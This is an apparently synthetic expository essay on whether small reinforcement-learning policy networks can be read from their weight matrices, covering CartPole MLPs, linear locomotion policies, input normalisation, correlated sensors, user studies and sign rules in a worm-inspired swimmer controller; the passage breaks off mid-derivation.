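# Reading small policy networks from their weights, and why dense multilayer perceptrons resist it

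## Policy networks, weight matrices and weight plots

A policy network is a neural network that controls an agent by turning what the agent observes into an action, or a score for each available action. Such networks play video games, land simulated spacecraft and make four-legged robots walk. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it. Once training stops, the weights and the wiring determine the network's response to every possible observation, so in one sense the whole controller is open to inspection. People can learn what some small controllers with few connections do by looking at their weights. The usual view is that they cannot do this for ordinary, fully connected networks, or not usefully, but the argument for that view has gaps.

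### A small control task and its network

CartPole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track. At each time step the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then picks an action, a push to the left or to the right. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each step on which the pole stays up earns one point of reward, up to 500 in an episode (one run from start to finish). Each push moves the cart and the pole, which changes the next observation and so affects the next push. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Training uses the reward, but the finished network computes its pushes without it.

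Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, solves CartPole with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of layers in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It has four inputs, two layers of 128 hidden units each, and two outputs, one score for each push. Hidden units are the ones in between, to which nobody has assigned a quantity in the world. Every layer performs the same computation:

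h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is the weight matrix, b holds one bias (a constant offset) per unit, and f is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. In the first layer of the CartPole network, W has 128 rows and 4 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the weight from input j to unit i, so each row holds all the weights into one unit, and each column holds all the weights from one input. Santana's notation puts the input's index first, which gives the transpose of W, with rows and columns swapped. A reader has to know which layout a weight file uses before interpreting it.

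Suppose that one row of the first matrix is (0, 0, 2, 1) and the bias is zero. The unit adds twice the pole's angle to the pole's angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity have no effect. If f is the ReLU function, max(0, z), the unit outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. So the unit is active when the pole leans right and is not swinging back too fast, or when it swings right fast enough to outweigh a lean to the left. This description of the unit is complete, and it is possible because each of the four columns corresponds to a named input.

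The other common activation function, tanh, maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. It keeps the sign of the sum but flattens out, so a large input to the unit has little more effect than a moderate one. With either function, a weight's influence depends on the current observation. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero contributes nothing, however large its outgoing weights. Without f, the layers would reduce to a single matrix mapping four observation values to two scores, and the hidden units could be ignored.

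In a dense layer, every input connects to every unit, so a layer with n inputs and m units has m × n weights and m biases. The CartPole network has 640 parameters in its first layer, 16,512 in its second and 258 in its last, for a total of 17,410. About 94% of them are weights between the two hidden layers. In a sparse network, most of the possible connections are absent, meaning their weights are fixed at zero.

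### Looking at a weight plot

A weight plot is a picture of a weight matrix. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) draws each weight as a circle, red if the weight is positive (excitatory) and blue if it is negative (inhibitory). The circle's lightness and diameter show the weight's magnitude.

It helps to check the margins of a weight plot first to see which side holds the inputs and whether the rows and columns are labelled. Each row then shows what drives one unit, and each column shows which units one input affects. A blank cell means that the input has no direct influence on the unit.

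The size of a weight is harder to interpret than its sign, because sizes are hard to compare unless the inputs share a scale. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted a linear formula to a trained CartPole policy and obtained a coefficient of 0.892 for the cart's position and 38.7 for the pole's angle. On a plot, the angle's coefficient would be about 43 times as large. However, an episode ends once the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts past 12 degrees, about 0.21 radians. If the formula takes raw units, the two terms therefore reach at most about 2.1 and 8.1, a ratio of less than four. Bhattasali and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scaling every observation to the range from −1 to 1.

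Even with a common scale, a plot of W leaves out the biases, the activation function and the observations that the agent actually meets.

### Two other methods

Reading weights is easily confused with recording activations, which means running the network and noting what its units output. Qian and colleagues record activations for policies that play two Atari games. Their heat maps show the values of 16 features, computed from the screen image, in ten game states, with the action taken in each. These values are direct evidence of what the units did in those ten states, but they do not show which weights produced them or what would happen in other states.

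Distillation replaces the network with a simpler model. The researcher runs the trained policy, collects pairs of observation and action, and fits a decision tree, a formula or a short program to imitate it. Qian and colleagues collect 1,000 episodes per environment for their Atari and lander experiments. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced roughly 40,000 small policies in a similar way. People then read the distilled copy, which may differ from the original policy and may itself be unreadable. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that trees distilled from policies often remain too complex for people to understand, and propose a way to prune them. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to a depth of three but report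 scores for the full trees.

A good distilled tree therefore does not show that anyone could have read the network's weights. If anything, the effort put into distillation suggests that most researchers do not expect to read them.

### The claim about hidden weights

In an appendix to their work on a controller for a four-legged robot, Bhattasali and colleagues show weight plots of their own sparse controller and, for comparison, of a trained MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units. The MLP takes 40 observations (three readings from each of 12 joints, plus four foot sensors), outputs 12 joint targets, and has 79,372 parameters. They write in the caption that its weights are difficult to interpret because "the rows and columns of hidden weights lack fixed meanings" and the signs "can change freely during training".

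That claim is a single sentence in a figure caption, and the paper reports no test in which anyone tried to read either network. It still states a common view clearly. Here, a row or column has a fixed meaning when it stands for the same known quantity in every trained copy of the network. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To interpret a weight, a reader needs fixed meanings for its row and its column.
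2. The hidden units of an MLP have no assigned quantities, and training can put any of them to any use, so the rows and columns of hidden weights have no fixed meanings.
3. A reader also benefits from knowing in advance whether a connection excites or inhibits, and in an MLP any weight may cross zero during training.
4. Hidden weights in a trained MLP are therefore difficult to interpret.

The caption assumes, without stating it, that units need fixed meanings, and this looks like the weakest step. Someone inspecting one particular robot wants to know what a unit does in that robot's network. A row of (0, 0, 2, 1) over four named observations shows this, even if another training run would put the unit in a different place or not produce it at all. The point about signs has a similar gap. After training, every nonzero weight has a definite sign, which the plot shows, but the reader had no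 reason to expect that sign and doesn't know the role of the units the weight connects.

Each column of an MLP's first matrix corresponds to an observation, and each row of its last matrix to an action, so these have fixed meanings. Only in the matrix between the hidden layers do neither the rows nor the columns have fixed meanings. In the robot's MLP, that matrix holds 65,536 weights, or 83% of all parameters, so the claim covers most of the network even if it applies only to that matrix. The claim is also only that reading the weights is "difficult", not that it is impossible.

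### Three grades of success

How difficult the weights are to interpret depends on what the reader has to achieve. It helps to distinguish three grades of successful reading:

1. The reader can say what a given unit responds to.
2. The reader can predict the action for a given observation.
3. The reader can predict behaviour over time, with the loop closed: whether the pole stays up, for instance, or the cart drifts off the end of the track.

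In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines terms for something close to the first two. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time. The essay has no counterpart to predicting behaviour over time, perhaps because Lipton focused on supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside.

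That definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". One pass through Santana's CartPole network takes 17,152 multiplications. At one per second, a person would need about four and three quarter hours to compute a single push, and 99 days for a full episode. The answers would be correct, but nobody would call this reading. Predicting actions only counts as an achievement if it takes the reader far less work than running the network by hand. Lipton also concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs.

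A model that predicts a policy's individual actions well may still predict its overall behaviour badly. Qian and colleagues also distilled policies for LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight observed quantities and four engine commands. For one policy they had trained with the DQN algorithm, a decision tree chose the same action as the original in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression in 73.0%. When each copy controlled the lander itself, the tree earned 45.6% of the original's return (its total reward over an episode) and the regression earned 198.4%. The tree matched more of the original's actions but flew much worse than the regression. The regression is also a poor guide to the original's behaviour, because anyone who used it to forecast the original's landings would expect them to go far better than they do.

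The closed loop is the likely explanation. One wrong command takes the lander to a state the original policy seldom reached, where the copy has had little training. Consistent with this, Kohler and colleagues found that copies did better when their training included states the copies themselves had reached.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as a pattern of actions that recurs across many episodes. In a hypothetical example, a music recommender plays the same song for 10% of queries. Each choice is unremarkable by itself, and only the pattern calls for an explanation. The paper's measure of behaviour uses only the policy's action probabilities, so it needs no simulation and takes little compute. However, it leaves out the effects of the actions, which any prediction of closed-loop behaviour has to include.

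### Measuring interpretability

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported no consensus on how to measure policy interpretability, and three years later Kohler and colleagues still found no clear definition. They proposed two substitutes for simulatability that require no human subjects. They rewrote each policy as plain Python, with every operation spelled out, then measured how long the program takes to compute one action and how many bytes it occupies. Trees rank as more interpretable than MLPs by computing time, but an MLP can rank above a tree with a similar number of parameters by program size. The results agree with older user studies, though those dealt largely with classifiers. Both measures capture the work of computing an action, and neither shows that a person could predict it.

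Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, not only ask how well they feel they understand. Qian and colleagues tested simulatability by having 50 participants work out which action a distilled tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. Because the test used a tree, it has little bearing on weight matrices. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) list satisfaction ratings, fidelity scores and prediction tests as the existing approaches. They propose instead to measure whether an explanation helps a coding agent repair a broken policy, and have published the design but no results so far.

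Prediction tests seem the most natural fit for weight reading, but a reader can easily pass them without using the weights. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. The same problem arises in CartPole, because anyone who knows the task will guess that the policy pushes toward the side where the pole is leaning, and will often be right without seeing the weights. A fair test therefore needs a second reader who knows the task but never sees the weights, and observations on which the policy does something that this reader would not guess.

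## Weights that join named quantities: linear policies and outer layers

A policy with no hidden units avoids the problem of unnamed rows and columns. A linear policy computes

a = Ks + b

A linear policy computes a = Ks + b, where s lists the sensor readings, a lists the motor commands, K is the weight matrix and b holds one constant per motor. In every trained copy, each column of K corresponds to the same sensor and each row to the same motor. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the change in motor i's command when sensor j rises by one unit and the other sensors stay the same. This change is the same at every observation, whereas the effect of a weight in a ReLU network can vary with the observation. If people can read any policy from its weights, they should be able to read a linear one.

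### Linear policies that walk

Until 2017, most work on simulated running used multi-layer networks. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear policies on six standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with bodies ranging from a swimmer to a humanoid. On the swimmer task, the linear policy scored 366, compared with 131 for a published neural network. On the other five tasks, the linear policies reached between 86% and 99.5% of the network's score.

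A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht trained linear policies on the same six bodies with an even simpler method (*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, 2018). The method draws random changes to the whole weight matrix, runs the policy with each change added and then subtracted, and moves the matrix toward the versions that earned more reward. Their best humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500 points, the highest published score at the time.

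Some of these scores make the policies look better than they are. The humanoid task gives 5 points for every step without a fall, and Mania and colleagues point out that a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Most of the 6,440 points that Rajeswaran and colleagues report for their linear humanoid could come from not falling, though most of the later score of 11,500 could not. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, linear policies reached 5,024 points after ten million steps, while a neural network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached about 11,500.

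The early linear policies were also brittle. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a walker started upright walked well, but fell after a small push and could not get up. They blame the narrow range of starting positions in training rather than linearity. When they sometimes started the walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, though with a less efficient gait than the neural network's. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) criticizes the benchmarks themselves, arguing that success on them has more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

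Later work has not settled the limits of linear policies. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies trained by imitation did reasonably well on several MuJoCo bodies, but not on the four-legged ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tests an even simpler controller, made of oscillators that produce a rhythm without using the sensors.

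These papers are about training policies, not interpreting their matrices, but one result matters for reading them. When Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 random seeds, some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl. The rows and columns of K stand for the same motors and sensors in all of these policies, but the entries must differ. The number of entries to read also varies widely between robots. The swimmer has 8 observations and 2 motors, so its K has 16 entries, while the humanoid has 376 observations and 17 motors, so its K has 6,392.

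### Switching between linear policies

In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) use a neural network to select one of several linear sub-policies at each time step, and that sub-policy alone computes the action. They compared versions with 8 and 64 sub-policies against SAC's usual network on 23 simulated control tasks. The normalised scores were 0.81 with 8 sub-policies, 0.85 with 64, and 0.87 for the usual network. The restriction therefore lowered scores only slightly on these tasks, although in longer runs on four of them the usual network ended up matching or beating both versions.

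An ordinary ReLU network is piecewise linear as well. Each ReLU unit is either active or silent, and as long as the pattern of active units stays the same, the whole network acts as one linear policy. For a network with two hidden layers, the weight matrix of that policy is

K(s) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the three weight matrices, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each silent one. The columns of K(s) are sensors and its rows are motors, so at any single observation a dense network has a matrix with names on both sides. Unfortunately, the matrix rarely lasts. Wabartha and Pineau counted about 950 different linear functions in a 1,000-step run of a simulated cheetah. Many of them may be nearly alike, since they share weights, so the count probably exaggerates how much a reader would have to learn. Shrinking the network did not help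 much. Networks that used fewer than 100 linear functions per run earned little more than 600 points, against about 800 for larger ones, while the design with 8 sub-policies did at least as well as the large networks.

With only eight sub-policies, a person can inspect all of them, as the paper does for a version of CartPole in which the cart first has to swing the pole up. The sub-policy that mostly keeps the pole upright has a negative weight on the cart's velocity, so it pushes left when the cart moves right. It also has a large positive weight on cos θ, where θ is the pole's angle. The paper interprets this to mean that the cart moves right when the pole leans right.

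That reading is correct only if θ is measured from the horizontal, which makes cos θ zero for an upright pole and positive for one leaning right. If θ were measured from the vertical, cos θ would be close to 1 for any nearly upright pole, whichever way it leaned, and the same weight would produce an almost constant push. A reader therefore needs to know both a column's label and the convention behind it.

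The network that picks the sub-policy in these control tasks has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that there is no readable explanation of its choices. A sensor with zero weight in every sub-policy could still affect the action by changing which sub-policy the network picks.

### The outer layers of an MLP

If an MLP has only one hidden layer, every weight has a named sensor or action at one end, and a reader can follow each hidden unit from sensors to actions. For example, the CartPole unit with incoming weights (0, 0, 2, 1) is active when the pole leans or swings to the right. If its outgoing weights are −1 to the left push and 3 to the right push, it shifts the policy towards pushing right in those states. The reader then has to do the same for the other units and add up their effects.

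With a second hidden layer, no hidden unit connects directly to both the inputs and the actions. The reader can still tell what a unit in the first hidden layer responds to, but not which action it makes more likely, because its output passes through the matrix between the hidden layers. A unit in the last hidden layer has outgoing weights that show which action it makes more likely, but its inputs come from unnamed units, so the reader can't tell from its incoming weights what it responds to.

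Even the last matrix can mislead when the outputs are scores for competing actions. If the policy picks the action with the highest score, only the differences between scores matter. A unit with a weight of 3 to the left push and 5 to the right push favours the right push, even though its weight to the left push is positive. A unit with a weight of 5 to both has no effect on the choice, although it would stand out on a weight plot.

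The first matrix raises the same difficulties as the K of a linear policy, because in both cases the weights multiply raw sensor readings.

### Units and normalisation

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the policy observes its position and velocity. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports a trained policy whose first-layer weights were up to 17 in size on velocity and at most 0.8 on the other inputs. Velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so a weight of 17 changes a unit's sum by about 2.4 over the full range. Position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, so a weight of 0.8 changes the sum by about 1.4. A plot of the weights would show a ratio of more than 20, although the ratio of their effects on the sum is about 1.7.

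As with the CartPole formula, the fair way to compare inputs is by weight times range, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its input. The same policy needs a weight about 57 times smaller if it takes an angle in degrees instead of radians.

Which range to use is less obvious. CartPole allows the pole 12 degrees of tilt, but a good policy may keep it within one or two, and the weight file contains neither range. The full range can be used to estimate how much a sensor could matter after a hard push, and the range during ordinary running to estimate how much it usually matters.

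Many training programs also rescale the inputs themselves. In the second version of their method, Mania and colleagues subtract each sensor's mean μⱼ, divide by its standard deviation σⱼ, and then apply a weight matrix M. Each term of the sum for motor i is therefore Mᵢⱼ(sⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ. Multiplying this out gives an ordinary linear policy with

Kᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / σⱼ

and a bias for motor i equal to minus the sum of Mᵢⱼμⱼ/σⱼ over all sensors.

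Mania and colleagues explain why they normalise with an example in which one sensor reads between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1. If the readings spread evenly over those ranges, the standard deviations are about 2.9 and 0.58. Two equal entries of 1 in M then correspond to 0.35 and 1.73 in K, with a bias of about −33. M is better for comparing sensors, because each entry gives the effect of one standard deviation, while K is the matrix to use for predicting a command from raw readings. Multiplying the entries of M by the raw ranges would count the scale twice.

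M by itself does not define the policy when inputs are normalised, as they are in the best linear humanoids. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear humanoid without normalisation. The standard deviations they used cover every state since training began, including the early falls, so they may not match the finished policy's gait. If a sensor never varies, the program treats its standard deviation as infinite, which makes its effective weight zero. But the random search keeps adding random changes to that sensor's column of M, so on a plot the column could look as busy as any other.

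### Correlated and duplicate sensors

Even when sensors are in comparable units, a large weight does not show that a sensor measures anything relevant to the action. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers often fit a linear formula to many channels of brain recordings, then use the weights to infer which parts of the brain carry a signal. Suppose that one channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly and are equal in size, although the second channel contains no signal. If the second channel recorded −d instead, the correct weights would be (1, 1), so the sign of a weight does not show whether a channel contains the signal either.

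In a second example, the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Alone, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04. The weighted combination reaches 0.92, and the large weight helps only by removing noise from the informative channel.

The general point is that the weights describe how to extract a signal from the channels, not how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Haufe and colleagues give a way to convert one into the other. In the notation of a linear policy it is

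A = Cₛ Kᵀ Cₐ⁻¹

where Cₛ is the covariance matrix of the sensor readings, Cₐ is that of the commands, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. With a single command, A is simply each sensor's covariance with the command, up to a common scale. In the heartbeat example the result is (1, 0) if the signal and the disturbance are independent, which correctly leaves out the second channel.

Robots could easily have sensors like these. For example, a gyroscope on a robot's leg might pick up the body's rotation plus the leg's own swing, while a joint sensor measures only the swing. A controller that keeps the body level would subtract the second reading from the first, using a strong negative weight from the joint's velocity to the motor. This weight corrects the gyroscope reading, but an engineer who saw it in a weight plot would probably take it for damping, which resists fast joint movement.

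The weight itself is still accurate. If a fault made only the joint sensor read too high, the command would change by exactly the amount the weight implies. Predicting the action for a given observation requires K, not A. The weights can be misleading about which sensors rise and fall with the command in ordinary running, and the conversion corrects this. But it can't be done from the weights alone. It also requires Cₛ, which someone has to measure while the policy runs, because the policy's own actions help determine which readings occur together.

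Duplicate sensors are an extreme case of correlation. If two sensors always give the same reading x, only the sum of their weights affects the action. When that sum is 1, wx + (1 − w)x = x for every value of w, so the weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (10, −9) all produce the same action. On a plot, the first pair looks like two equal influences, the second like one sensor that is used and one that isn't, and the third like two strong influences in opposition. More generally, adding a matrix N to K leaves the actions unchanged as long as Ns = 0 for every observation s that occurs. For the same reason, a sensor whose reading hardly varies is nearly a duplicate of the bias.

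The details of training then determine how the weight is split between the two sensors. Plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A penalty on the squares of the weights pushes them toward an equal split. The column stands for the same sensor in every trained copy, but the number in it may be largely an accident of training. When sensors are correlated, a reader who knows what every row and column stands for can therefore still misread the matrix.

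How the weight is split between the two sensors matters if one fails. Suppose the second sensor sticks at zero. The policy with weights (1, 0) still sends the proper command, the one with (0.5, 0.5) sends half of it, and the one with (10, −9) sends ten times as much. A reader could predict these errors from the weights, but not from recordings of normal operation.

### What people do with displayed weights

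The largest experiments on whether displayed weights are helpful to people involved a model of apartment prices, not a policy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants predicted a linear model's price estimates for New York apartments, then estimated the actual prices themselves. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw.

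The design included people who never saw the weights but had the same task and the same ten practice apartments, which is the comparison a test of weight reading needs. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw two weights predicted the model's output better than any other group. Those who saw eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. The comparison for eight weights was not part of the original plan.

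Correlated inputs may have contributed. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to compensate for its separate weights on bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. The design cannot separate this from the effect of having more numbers to deal with.

Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at catching its errors. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

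The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the suspicion that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Without a warning, participants who saw the weights again corrected the price less. When a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was not significant. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show what participants were attending to.

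In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to decide which of two models was more accurate. The simplest method, a linear regression, helped them most, but unlike in the earlier test, the number of features had no detectable effect. Perhaps choosing the more accurate model requires less arithmetic than predicting a model's output.

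These participants were mostly members of the public, they saw one case at a time, and no prediction affected the next case. An engineer who inspects a controller has more training and more time, but also has to account for the closed loop, in which each action affects later inputs. Some evidence suggests that experts can use weights in a way these participants did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their trick apartments by looking at the model's weights, and could see from the large weight on bathrooms where the model would go wrong.

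## What excitatory and inhibitory signs tell a reader: the worm-inspired swimmer

Changing a sensor's units, or dividing its readings by their standard deviation, changes the size of a weight but not its sign. The signs on a weight plot are therefore more dependable than the sizes. In some networks, the signs alone show which way an output moves when an input rises, even through several hidden layers.

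### The sign rule

A path is a chain of connections from an input to an output. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* (Rozum and Albert, 2022), a review of ways to steer networks of genes and proteins, defines the sign of a path as the product of the signs of its connections. A path is therefore positive if it has an even number of negative weights, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU and tanh, and all paths from an input x to an output y have the same sign. Raising x while holding the other inputs fixed then never lowers y if that sign is positive, and never raises y if it is negative. This holds whatever the sizes of the weights and biases.

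The derivative of the output shows why:

∂y/∂x = sum over all paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the activation slopes)

The slopes are never negative, so each term either has the sign of its path or is zero. If all the paths are positive, the sum can't be negative. Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) give the same argument one layer at a time in *MonoNet*. If a layer's weights are non-negative, its output never falls when its input rises, and stacking such layers preserves this.

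The guarantee fails when two paths from an input to an output have opposite signs. Take one input x and two hidden ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). If the output is y = h₁ + 2h₂, both paths are positive, so y never falls as x increases. If y = h₁ − 2h₂, the output is 1 at x = 1, 0 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 3, so it rises and then falls. If y = h₁ − 0.5h₂, the signs are the same as in the second network, but the output is 1, 1.5 and 2 at those points. A reader who saw only the signs could not tell these last two networks apart.

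In a dense network, paths nearly always disagree. If each weight's sign were set by a coin flip, all paths from a given input to a given output would agree in one out of 512 networks with a single hidden layer of ten units, and in about one out of 10³⁰ with two such layers. Training does not set signs at random, but it does not specifically favor agreement. The rule is mostly useful when a designer has imposed the signs, or when the network is so sparse that few paths exist.

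Biologists have also used the rule in reverse. In *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus*, Ascensao, Datta and colleagues (2016) proved a version for networks that change over time and applied it to the tuberculosis bacterium. As oxygen ran out, the activity of a gene called *sigE* kept rising, while *icl1*, a gene further down the chain, peaked on day 3 and then fell. The accepted wiring diagram had only activating links between the two genes. Under the theorem, those links alone could not produce the fall, so the diagram had to be missing a negative path. The first candidate, repression of an intermediate gene by a protein called ClgR, did not fit all the measurements. They concluded that something must alter the activity of another protein, σB, after the cell has made it.

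### The worm's circuit as a policy network

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that swims by passing bends along its body from head to tail. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* (Bhattasali, Zador and Engel, 2022) translates the worm's locomotion circuit into a policy for a simulated swimmer, a chain of six links with five motorised joints. The paper calls this design a Neural Circuit Architectural Prior (NCAP), a policy network whose wiring and signs come from an animal's nervous system. The four-legged robot controller whose weight plots appeared earlier is a later NCAP.

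Every joint of the swimmer has a module with four units. Two of them, named B-neurons after a class of motor neuron in the worm, sit on the dorsal (back) and ventral (belly) sides. The other two are the muscles on those sides. For a joint behind the head, let q be the angle of the joint in front of it, scaled to run from −1 (fully ventral) to 1 (fully dorsal). The circuit splits this reading into a dorsal part, q⁺ = max(0, q), and a ventral part, q⁻ = max(0, −q). The module then computes

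d = f(w_prop q⁺ + w_speed (1 − s))

v = f(w_prop q⁻ + w_speed (1 − s))

D = f(w_ipsi d + w_contra v)

V = f(w_ipsi v + w_contra d)

a = D − V

The B-neurons are d and v, the muscles are D and V, and a is the torque on the joint, positive towards the dorsal side. The speed command s runs from 0 (stop) to 1 (full speed), so 1 − s acts as a brake. In the paper's equations, f is ReLU. "Prop" is short for proprioception, the sense of one's own posture, while "ipsi" and "contra" mean same side and opposite side. The weights w_prop and w_ipsi cannot be negative, and w_speed and w_contra cannot be positive. All modules share the same weights.

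The head joint has no joint in front of it, so an oscillator provides the rhythm. Its B-neurons compute

d = f(w_osc o_d + w_turn r + w_speed (1 − s))

v = f(w_osc o_v + w_turn l + w_speed (1 − s))

where w_osc and w_turn are positive. The oscillator signals o_d and o_v take turns: o_d is 1 for 30 time steps while o_v is 0, and then they swap. The commands r and l, each between 0 and 1, steer the swimmer right and left.

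Each unit here stands for the same known quantity in every trained copy, so the rows and columns of all the weight matrices have fixed meanings. This includes the matrices between hidden layers, whose rows and columns have no fixed meaning in an ordinary MLP.

### Working out the directions

Four paths lead from the angle of one joint to the torque on the next. The step from q to q⁻ is negative because the ventral reading q⁻ falls as q rises. The step from V to a is also negative.

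| Path | Signs of the steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| q → q⁺ → d → D → a | + + + + | + |
| q → q⁺ → d → V → a | + + − − | + |
| q → q⁻ → v → V → a | − + + − | + |
| q → q⁻ → v → D → a | − + − + | + |

All four products are positive, so the torque never falls as the joint in front bends further towards the dorsal side. The torque is zero when that joint is straight. A bend therefore drives the next joint towards the same side or not at all, whatever sizes training gives the weights. Each joint tends to bend the same way as the one in front of it, so a bend that the oscillator starts at the head can travel to the tail.

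Steering is also easy to read from the signs. The right-turn command r reaches the head's torque through d, which excites the dorsal muscle and inhibits the ventral one, and both paths are positive. Both paths from the left-turn command l are negative. The right-turn command therefore pushes the head towards the dorsal side, and the left-turn command pushes it towards the ventral side.

The rule doesn't determine how speed affects the torque. Releasing the brake raises both B-neurons, which push the joint in opposite directions, so the paths from s to the torque have opposite signs. This is expected, since going faster ought to strengthen whichever bend is under way. To see that it does, the reader has to notice that only one of q⁺ and q⁻ can be above zero at a time. A B-neuron without a signal from its own side stays silent however far the brake is released. Releasing the brake therefore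 acts only through the other side, where it can only strengthen the torque in the direction of the bend.

### One module in numbers

All the weights have a magnitude of 1 at the start of training, which makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the joint in front is bent halfway towards the dorsal side, so q = 0.5.

At full speed the brake is 0, and d = f(0.5) = 0.5. The ventral B-neuron outputs 0, the dorsal muscle contracts by 0.5, and the torque is 0.5. At a speed of 0.7 the brake subtracts 0.3, which leaves a torque of 0.2. At a speed of 0 the dorsal B-neuron's sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so ReLU returns 0 and the joint receives no torque.

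Lowering the speed subtracts from the module's response to a bend rather than scaling it. At a speed of 0.7, the module doesn't respond to any bend smaller than 0.3, and at 0.5 it already gives no torque for this half bend. The signs show that the brake opposes movement, but not this threshold.

They don't guarantee that the stop command works, either. With s = 0, a module behind the head is silent for every possible bend only if

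w_prop ≤ |w_speed|

because the largest bend is 1. If training raised w_prop to 1.5 while w_speed stayed at −1, any bend larger than two thirds would get past the brake, and a full bend would still produce a torque of 0.5 when w_ipsi is 1. A reader who saw a negative weight from the brake and concluded that the swimmer can always be stopped would be wrong.

The head module has a stricter condition, because the oscillator and a steering command can add up. It is guaranteed to be silent at s = 0 only if w_osc + w_turn ≤ |w_speed|, which fails even at the starting values. With a full right turn and zero speed, the dorsal B-neuron receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 during half of each cycle, so the head would push towards the dorsal side at full torque while the rest of the body stayed slack.

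### An inhibitory weight with no effect

In straight swimming, w_contra has no effect on the torque, though it would look important on a weight plot. It is as large as any other weight at the start, and its role is easy to describe: when one side contracts, the other relaxes.

Without steering, the inhibitory weight w_contra has no effect on the muscles, because only one B-neuron in each module can be active at a time. If the dorsal one is active, then v = 0, so D = w_ipsi d. The ventral muscle receives w_contra d, which is negative or zero, and ReLU turns this into zero. The ventral muscle would also be at zero without inhibition, because nothing excites it.

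At full speed the modules behind the head reduce to

a = w_prop w_ipsi q

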